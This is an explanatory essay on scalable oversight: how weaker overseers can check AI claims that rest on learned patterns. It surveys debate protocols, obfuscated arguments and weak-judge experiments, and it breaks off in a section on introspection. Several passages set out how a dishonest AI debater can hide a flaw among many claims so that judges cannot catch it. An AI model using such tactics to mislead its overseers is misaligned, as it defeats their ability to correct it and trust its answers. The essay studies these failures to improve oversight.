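# How Non-Experts Can Check AI Claims That Rest on Patterns or Skill Instead of Argument

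## Claims supported by argument and claims supported by experience

AI systems now give answers that the people relying on them could not have worked out. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI. The overseer is whoever has to decide whether to accept the AI's claim but lacks the expertise to reach the answer alone, such as a patient, judge or regulator. If the AI can back its claim with an argument, the overseer can at least try to follow it. But some correct answers come with no argument. A system that has learned from many past cases may be right about new ones even when nobody, including its makers, can give reasons that a person could check. People have long had the same problem with human experts, so much of the thinking about it predates AI.

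Suppose an AI screens 1,000 chemical compounds for liver toxicity, 100 of which are toxic. It has learned from older compounds whose effects on the liver were recorded, and it flags some of the new ones as toxic without explaining why. It catches 80% of the toxic compounds, or 80, and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe ones, or 45. Of the 125 compounds it flags, 64% are toxic.

That 64% may look low to anyone who has heard only the other two percentages. Each of the 45 wrong flags is a false positive, a safe compound that the AI marks as toxic, and there are so many of them because safe compounds outnumber toxic ones nine to one. The share of toxic compounds in the whole batch, here 10%, is the base rate: how common the thing claimed is among all the cases considered. If b is the base rate, s the share of toxic compounds that the AI catches, and f the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags,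 then

share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If the base rate is 1% and the AI is unchanged, 10 of the 1,000 compounds are toxic. The AI flags 8 of them, along with about 50 that aren't toxic, so only about 14% of its flags are correct. An overseer who doesn't know the base rate can't work out from the AI's accuracy how likely a flagged compound is to be toxic.

This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which compounds are toxic. Such ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the source under test, is hard to get for liver toxicity. *Integrating multi-type features and knowledge graph for graded prediction* describes a model that predicts liver injury from drugs. To test it on new cases, the researchers took toxic drugs from a reference list, searched a second database for definitive evidence that each was toxic, and left out any whose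 status might be ambiguous. They then added non-toxic drugs, which gave them a test set of 13 toxic and 4 non-toxic drugs. The model classified all four non-toxic drugs correctly, but this is weak evidence because a model that wrongly flags one safe drug in five would still get all four right about 41% of the time. Leaving out the ambiguous drugs makes the correct answers more certain, but the test then doesn't measure how well the model does on drugs doctors are unsure about.

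The 80% and the 5% also come from one set of compounds and may not hold for another. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a source learned from or was tested on and the cases people use it for. *ERβ-Score*, a paper on a model that predicts which compounds act on an estrogen receptor, shows how steeply performance can drop. The researchers sorted 339 test compounds by how closely their structure resembled that of compounds in the training data. The model scored 0.87 on the 316 that resembled them and 0.41 on the 23 that did not. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Twenty-three compounds are too few to give a precise second score, but there is no sign that the model was useful on them.

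### Two ways to know something

A non-expert can ask the AI why it flagged a compound, but whether that can work depends on the kind of knowledge behind the flag. Barnes and Christiano ran experiments on debate, an oversight protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, using people in place of the AIs. In *Debate update* (2020), they then proposed a working hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning about implications, as in logic and computation. The other is learning and generalizing from data, which includes pattern matching and Bayesian updating (revising probabilities as evidence arrives).

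They don't argue for this division at any length, and it is rough, but the two ways of knowing give an overseer very different things to check. A stepwise argument is a chain of reasons in which each step can be right or wrong separately, so an overseer who can judge every step can, in principle, judge the whole. In practice, a long argument may contain a flaw that nobody can locate. A pattern-based claim, such as the toxicity flag, rests on an observed regularity or a learned skill and has no steps to check.

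Researchers disagree about how much of what AIs get right is like the toxicity flag. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has some argument behind it, perhaps a very long one, whose individual steps a person could understand. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, lean the other way. They observe that research on scalable oversight mostly assumes that an AI's advantage over people lies in computation. They think it more likely lies in facts about the world that the AI has learned and people haven't. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. Even a very advanced computer is unlikely to manage the worst cases, so it is more likely that AlphaFold has learned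 something about the cases that nature produces.

The paper makes this case only briefly and is mostly about something else. AIs have also recently surpassed people in mathematics, where claims must be supported by argument. But if the case is even partly right, much of what makes AIs useful is knowledge supported by experience.

### Regularities, skills and mixtures

A pattern-based claim is easier for an overseer to check when people can state the pattern, even if they cannot explain it. Suppose the screening AI supplied a rule that four out of five compounds containing a certain ring of atoms damage the liver. Even if no chemist can explain why the ring would do harm, the overseer can understand the rule, pick out the compounds it covers and count how many damage the liver.

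Someone with a tacit skill gets answers right without even a rule to follow, and cannot fully put into words how. In the classic account, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride without trouble. Polanyi found the same thing in more intellectual work. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they can't use that knowledge until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Classifying insects, of which there were some 800,000 known species, took many years of practice. Everyone can pick out a familiar face, though any description they could give would fit millions of other people.

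Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we recognize a face, we attend to the whole face and rely on its features without attending to them. We have trouble describing what we know only by relying on it. We can't just switch our attention to the details, because that disrupts the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

The cyclist's wrong idea is the troubling part for an overseer. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables to subjects and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. A person can therefore have a real skill and sincerely describe it wrongly, and an overseer who judged the skill by the description would reject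 a good source.

Tacit knowledge can later become explicit. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but he points out that people had the skill before anyone studied it. Similarly, chemists might one day work out what the screening AI is detecting, and an argument would then support its flags as well as a pattern.

The most common case may be a claim that rests on both argument and experience. An AI might report that a compound can damage the liver because it breaks down in the body into a second substance, which kills liver cells. The overseer can see that the conclusion follows from the premises. But if the first premise is a learned prediction with nothing further behind it, the argument is only as good as a skill that the overseer can't judge by examining how it works. Barnes and Christiano describe human experts in a similar position. They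 write that experts seem to be justified in being 90% confident on far more questions than they could, in reasonable time, support with an argument that earns that confidence and whose every step a layperson could check. Experts reason compactly because they have concepts that laypeople lack, and their trust in those concepts may come from experience. A reply to the post imagines a physicist whose only objection to a line of argument is that, after many physics problems, this approach feels as if it will get messy.

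Polanyi held that all understanding is tacit, including the understanding of an explicit statement. If so, somebody checking a proof line by line also relies on a skill that they can't put into words, and the distinction between argument and experience becomes less clear. I think the distinction still holds for oversight, because it matters who has the tacit skill. An overseer can follow each step of a good stepwise argument using understanding they already have, whereas the toxicity flag relies on a skill that only the AI has.

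### How people find a claim and what supports it

An AI can reach an answer by obscure means and still produce something that anyone can check. This happened in July 2026 with the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Such a map can be undone near any point where a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is not zero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

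The Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on the problem and announced a counterexample on July 20. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explained why brute force was so unlikely to find it. For a map of this degree, a constant determinant could require as many as 1,299 equations to hold at once, while a generic polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

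To check the map, you work out its Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Then you put in the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). A map that sends three points to one place can't be undone, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions (in two it remained open). Somebody with school algebra and some patience can check the three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. A geometric account of why such a map exists came only afterwards, and Tao still had no fully satisfying explanation for one piece of it.

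The overseer doesn't need to know whether Fable found the map through something like a mathematician's trained intuition or by reasoning its way there. The claim rests on a calculation, so it is not a pattern-based claim, however much learning from examples went into finding it. Conversely, a pharmacologist may design a drug by careful reasoning from theory, but the reason to believe it works is that patients in a trial got better.

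Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the term "verifiability without transparency" for the general idea that a user can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or a supporting derivation, without access to how the AI produced it. They also warn that an AI's explanation of its answer can be plausible without describing how the answer arose. Suppose the screening AI is asked why it flagged a compound and gives a plausible explanation based on the compound's chemistry. If the overseer checks the chemistry and finds it correct, the overseer has gained an argument for the flag, whether or not that chemistry played any part in producing it. If the overseer can't check the chemistry, the explanation adds little, and the flag still rests on the pattern.

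### The novice's problem

The same difficulty arises with human experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice, who has no opinions in the field worth relying on, could be justified in trusting one of two disagreeing experts over the other. Many of the statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice is also poorly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

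Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts offer for their own views and against their rival's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people in a position to rate them, which include formal credentials;
- signs of interests or biases;
- the experts' track records.

The screening AI offers no argument for its claims, which is the first of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. One could always train a second AI and see whether it agrees. But Goldman shows that, given that the first source has made the claim, a second source's agreement adds weight only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who repeats whatever a guru believes adds nothing, and the same could be true of a second AI that learned from the same faulty records as the first. Outsiders can often find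 out about a source's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. Goldman thinks past results may be the novice's best evidence of the five, though a novice often cannot get them.

A fair objection is that using the list well takes some of the expertise the novice lacks, such as knowing which credentials mean anything and which experts work independently of one another. Goldman doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and calls the outcome "a cause for neither elation nor gloom."

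Goldman's account also fits AI imperfectly. Goldman focuses on intellectual experts and sets aside violinists and billiards players, while admitting that the boundary isn't sharp. The screening AI falls on that boundary, because it answers factual questions, as a toxicologist would, but gives no more argument for its answers than a billiards player gives for a shot. Goldman's novice also has two rival experts to compare, whereas an overseer may have to decide whether to believe a single AI with no rival.

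### Checking the claim and checking its source

Goldman's distinction between two ways an argument can persuade a listener carries over best. The listener may accept the conclusion because the premises are true and support it. Or the listener may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other cannot, infer that the first knows more, and believe the conclusion for that reason. In the second case, the listener has a reason to think the expert's reasons are good but never acquires those reasons.

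The same distinction between checking a claim and checking its source applies when there is no argument. A laboratory can check the claim about a flagged compound by testing the compound on liver cells, without involving the AI. The overseer can check the source by looking at how the AI has done on compounds with known effects, who built it and who stands to gain. At best, this produces a figure like the 64%, which describes flagged compounds as a group. The figure applies to the compound being tested only if that compound is representative of the group, which it may not be if its structure is unlike anything the AI learned from.

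Checking claims one by one gives firmer answers, but an overseer who could test all 1,000 compounds would have little need of the AI. Testing only the 125 flagged compounds takes an eighth of the work and finds 80 of the 100 toxic ones, leaving 20 among the 875 untested compounds. An overseer who could run only 25 tests could pick flagged compounds at random. The tests would show which of those 25 are toxic, and the number of toxic ones would roughly indicate how far to trust the AI about the other 100 flagged compounds.

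## Why oversight by stepwise argument misses learned knowledge

A laboratory can test a flagged compound on liver cells, but many claims an AI might make have no such test, or have one that comes too late. Researchers in scalable oversight have therefore mostly looked for ways to check claims by argument. They hope that a person can judge an argument too long for anyone to read, because AIs will find the one part that matters. Much theory supports this hope for knowledge that people could, in principle, have reached by reasoning. The theory is much less useful to an overseer deciding whether to believe the toxicity flag.

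### How debate divides a question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most useful true information, and one AI's gain is the other's loss. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, training on many such debates should teach the AIs to answer truthfully. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of argument to the point that decides the choice, without mentioning the beaches or the weather.

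Iterated amplification, which Christiano and others proposed in the same year, also depends on dividing questions. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI, and combines the answers. The developers then train the AI to produce the combined answer directly, and the person can use the improved AI to answer the parts of a harder question.

Counting prime numbers shows how much work the division can save. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499, and Bob disagrees. Alice must say how many of them are below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,961 primes in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob disputes that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge does some subtraction and checks whether that one number is prime,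 instead of checking a million numbers.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge examines one AI's answer, the method covers NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it covers PSPACE, the problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

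The proof makes the large assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could expose Alice only because he knew which half of the range she had miscounted, and unlimited computing power guarantees that he always knows. The proof also assumes that every line of argument ends in something the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues remark that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

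Their one experiment had such an ending. The judge was a program that could recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels, which the debaters chose and revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Recognizing a digit is a learned skill, so debate can work on questions of pattern. But this judge already had the skill and lacked only the evidence, whereas the overseer of the screening AI can see a compound's whole structure and still not know how to interpret it.

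The 2018 paper already describes some of these problems. Many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. Some judgements depend on concepts the judge doesn't have. Even a dispute about the average of a large data set would force the debaters to split the data into smaller and smaller subsets and describe each in terms the judge understood.

### Writing out the whole argument

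Doubly-efficient debate, a later protocol, doesn't assume that AIs have unlimited computing power, which real AIs lack. Suppose a person could settle a question by following a plan with T steps, some of which call for human judgement. For example, to find out whether caffeine helps students learn, a researcher might collect the published studies, discard those with clearly flawed methods, and combine the results of the rest. The researcher would have to judge which methods are clearly flawed, and there may be hundreds of studies.

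Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the plan asks for judgement. Bob looks for a step that she got wrong. The human judge rules only on that step, and Alice loses if Bob is right about it. The number of human judgements stays constant however many steps, T, the plan has. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, no matter how much computation the dishonest one uses. For a plan with a million steps, T log T is about 20 million, up to a constant factor, which is little work for a computer.

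However, somebody has to write out all T steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes software and would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. That is laborious but possible, whereas it's much less clear what the T steps would be for the toxicity flag. The AI's skill came from many recorded cases, and a person might have to work through nearly all of them to reach the same conclusion. T could then be as large as the entire training data, while the AI, using the shortcut it has learned, needs perhaps T^(1/100) steps. With T that large, work proportional to T log T would no longer be practical.

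A record of every multiplication the AI performed to produce the flag wouldn't give anyone a reason to think that the compound is toxic. A person could check any of the multiplications, but even a complete and correct record would show only that the AI had calculated its output properly.

Theorists represent the gap between what people can judge and what the AI has learned with two oracles, imaginary boxes that respond to any question in one step. Oracle H gives human judgements, and oracle D gives the answers of the AI's learned heuristics. Each responds with yes, no or "I don't know". D gives the same answer as H whenever H answers yes or no, and it also answers some questions that H cannot. The theorists assume that a person could reach any of D's answers through a longer series of human judgements.

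Suppose Alice's argument has t steps, each of which relies on one answer from D, and each answer takes t human steps to unpack. Writing everything out takes t² steps, or a million if t is 1,000. If Alice writes only the top level and Bob chooses one answer for her to unpack, she writes 2,000 steps in all. With k levels instead of two, she writes about k × t steps rather than t^k.

But Bob has to choose the right answer to unpack. If D's real response to all of Alice's questions is "I don't know", she can make up answers, and Bob, who relies on the same heuristics, can't tell which of her answers is false.

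### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano call a long argument obfuscated when its conclusion is wrong but neither debater can find the flawed step. Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable.

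The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be wrong, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, and such numbers are chosen to be hard to factor. If the judge picks a half at random, the dishonest debater divides it again, and soon there are many small ranges, nearly all of which contain no factor. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains a mistake that is hard to find, so the judge sees two long arguments in which almost every step examined holds up.

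Barnes and Christiano don't believe this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be easy to find and factors are not, so failing to find a mistake supports the proof, while failing to find factors is little evidence about whether they exist. But this reply works only if the honest debater can convince the judge that a flaw would have been found. Barnes and Christiano note that this may be untrue, that the debater may not know it, or that the debater may know it for a reason they can't convey, such as an intuition from having seen many examples.

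Learned knowledge can therefore be a problem even when the claim under debate has a stepwise argument. A mathematician who has read thousands of proofs may be sure that a mistake in this one would have become apparent by now. They may be right but have nothing to show the judge. The reply to the post about an imagined physicist with a feeling about messy problems concludes more generally that debate probably doesn't work well for supervising knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. It adds that imitative generalisation, in which people judge what the AI has learned instead of each answer, is an attempt to fill this gap.

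The evidence that people can construct such arguments on ordinary questions comes from debates between humans. Barnes and Christiano's debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Workers from an online platform were poor judges, so the researchers began to screen them. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for them to solve themselves. The researchers also repeatedly revised the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, for example by adding a form of cross-examination. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could still build an argument indistinguishable from an honest one for every physics question they studied.

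The recipe can be written in simple logic. Someone defending a false answer F chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the if-then claim is false because F is false, and if A is false, the if-then claim is automatically true because it applies only when A is true. The defender then supports each claim the same way with a fresh statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one.

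Honest arguments didn't look very different from dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that each had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been laid out. Where the debaters disagreed about the probabilities of claims at the ends of the branches, the widest gap was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

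Barnes and Christiano present all this through worked examples and don't report how often judges went wrong. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The debates show that capable people who know the tactic can use it, but not how often AIs would discover it in training. Barnes and Christiano still took the possibility seriously enough to give up their original hope. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof short enough to write out in full and check, where the checker may use random choices.

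Amplification has the same weakness. Someone can divide a question into parts that the AI can't answer, and you can't always tell a bad division from a good one without working through every part. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would still need before anyone could rely on it to align superintelligent AI.

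### Can every computation become an argument?

The broadest reply rests on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can imitate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's processing are both computations, so it seems that a human could retrace, step by step, how an AI reached any conclusion, also with at most a polynomial slowdown.

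But n¹⁰⁰ is a polynomial, and at that rate ten steps for the AI would become 10¹⁰⁰ steps for people, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The thesis rules out knowledge that is beyond human steps in principle, but an overseer needs an argument that somebody can finish. Like the multiplication record, even a short imitation would reproduce the AI's answer without showing that the answer is true.

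Irving and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that we may not want answers that nobody can explain. If an AI that explains itself arrives only somewhat later than one that doesn't, waiting for it might do little harm. That is sensible advice for an AI that drafts laws, but it has an obvious drawback in drug screening. The AI flagged 125 compounds without explanation, including 80 of the 100 toxic ones, and a laboratory that ignored those flags would have to find the 80 some other way.

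### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, is meant to keep the efficiency of dividing an argument while removing the reward for hiding a flaw. Alice still divides a claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat this on that subclaim until a person can judge the result. Alice scores when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and later rounds count for more.

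Suppose Alice has hidden one falsehood among five subclaims, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob can give each subclaim a 20% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, his error falls to about four points. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do about this well, on average over the questions, with effort not too far above Alice's. However, the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each division. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each division has to produce only a few subclaims.

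The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can defeat her by slightly doubting everything. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of which have to be right. If Bob thinks exactly one step is false but has no idea which, he can say that each step is 99% likely to be correct and still maintain that the proof is certainly wrong.

Alice can win honestly only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If a conclusion depends on what most studies say, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. For the proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. When Alice has no sufficiently stable argument, the protocol doesn't guarantee that she can win, even if she is right. A dishonest Alice still can't profit, so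 the overseer is safe from being misled but may not learn the answer. (An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability, which the 2026 version corrects.)

Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) announced the protocol. Commenting on the post, Barnes admired the technical work but thought it shouldn't substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. The difficulty in those examples was telling a certain kind of honest argument from its dishonest imitation, and a judge who rejects both avoids being fooled but still can't tell which is which. Barnes added that AIs may know things for which no human-understandable argument exists. One example was unsupervised translation, in which an AI learns to translate without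 any examples of translated text. Barnes thought the honest side would probably have no compact and stable argument in that case, and Irving agreed.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer, but a judge may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent. The exchange predates the correction to the definition, but the corrected version still excludes long arguments in which every step is essential, so Barnes's criticism still applies.

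### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few of them, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds based on how much the conclusion depends on it, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

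They imagine an AI doing research that has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting that test. If most papers don't meet it, at least a sixth of all the papers are false entries on her list. That is a quarter of the list, so checking one entry at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she had listed only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry would be enough to change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. The rules let him reject that argument instead of checking every paper.

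With d levels of division, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρ^d. For example, with three levels, 99 subclaims at each division, and a ρ of 4, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64 in one run and about 99% over 300 runs. Bob never needs to know which subclaim is false, so Alice can't protect herself by choosing subclaims that are hard to evaluate. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average.

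Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When an argument needs every step, ρ equals the number of steps, and sampling takes as much work as checking them all. Sampling helps when an argument rests on plentiful evidence and doesn't need all of it.

This helps with one sort of pattern-based claim. Alice might use the earlier rule, that four out of five compounds with a certain ring of atoms damage the liver, to argue that most such compounds do. She lists the four-fifths she says are harmful. If the majority claim is false, at least three-eighths of her list must be wrong, and ten random checks against laboratory records would find an error about 99% of the time. The judge only needs to know enough chemistry to recognize the ring and read a record, although somebody has to make sure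 that Alice hasn't left harmless compounds out of the count.

It doesn't help with the toxicity flag, because the AI can't list the older compounds it is relying on or explain what makes the new one similar to them, so Bob has nothing to sample from. These protocols work for regularities that people can state, but not for tacit skills.

### If the AI's advantage comes from learning

If Lechner and colleagues are right that AI's advantage over people lies more in what it has learned than in computation, theorists have mostly studied the wrong advantage. Irving and colleagues, for example, ask what a judge with less computing power than the debaters can verify, but not how the AI came to know the answer.

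Lechner and colleagues instead study debate as a way of learning. The debaters face a series of questions and don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. They hear the verdict after each debate but never see the correct answer. As a result, rivalry can lead to more mistakes. On one problem in the paper, debaters who each try to minimize their own avoidable losses can propose the wrong answer half of the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake.

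Their result on fallible judges is more worrying. Let d be the most mistakes the best cooperative learner can make when the judge never errs. (The learner makes no random choices.) For every d, there are problems on which k wrong verdicts can force on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. If d is 20 and a judge gets 50 verdicts wrong out of 10,000, the learner could make about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. A judge who errs half a percent of the time would then produce an AI that errs about 10% of the time.

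The researchers constructed these problems for the proof, and typical problems may be easier. They also give a method that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average. But a judge will presumably give more wrong verdicts on questions they understand poorly, and overseers understand questions of learned skill least.

However, the model doesn't fully capture the concern that motivates it. Lechner and colleagues define the correct answer as the one the judge would reach if the debaters argued perfectly, so the AI has to learn which arguments work on this judge. The model can't represent a fact that no argument could establish, such as toxicity that the AI recognizes in a compound but can't explain.

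### Experiments with weak judges

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether debate helps a weaker judge in practice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used AI models for every role. A stronger model proposed a solution to a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where the solver must work out the rule that changes one grid of colours into another.

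The researchers scored the judges on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the solution for itself:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
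| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it was mainly because the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues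 acknowledge that, with only five pairs, their explanation of why debate helped is still a hypothesis.

A judge could check the answers in this experiment step by step. A critic can offer an input on which a program fails, and the judge can trace what the program does with it. For a puzzle, the critic can point to an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. If debate helps only when the judge checks the criticism, it should help least with pattern-based claims, where the judge can't check the claim or an objection to it and has to take both on trust. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also help in fields where answers are harder to verify, but they didn't test it there.

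In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to testimony. They asked 507 people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, selecting participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Some participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, and chose again. For example, one question about supersonic passenger aircraft was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

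Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser arguing for one of the statements, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started about ten points lower, so its final lead of about nine points is smaller than its improvement. Even after a debate, judges were wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their confidence was some guide to whether they were right. When the researchers pooled these judges with others who had read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, overall accuracy was 61.3%, and answers given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time.

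AI judges didn't benefit consistently from debate. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An overseer who used a small model to judge debates might therefore do worse than one who asked the same model directly.

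Readers can't deduce whether the statements in Carro and colleagues' experiment are true. To judge what kind of flight crashed in 2000, for example, they have to rely on background knowledge and on which debater's account is more coherent. But the statements were documented facts, and each debater could give a coherent argument about them. Two AIs debating the toxicity flag would have no such argument to give unless they made one up.

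## What questioning the source can reveal

The toxicity flag comes with no argument, but the overseer can still ask the AI why it flagged the compound. The overseer can also ask about related cases, such as the same compound described in another way, and check whether the answers are consistent. Asking why works only if the AI can identify how it reached its answer, and people often can't do this for their own judgments.

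### Asking why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In one study, passers-by compared articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the right-most far more often than the others. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the article's position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. In the best-known version, the articles were identical pairs of stockings, so no difference in quality could have explained the choice.

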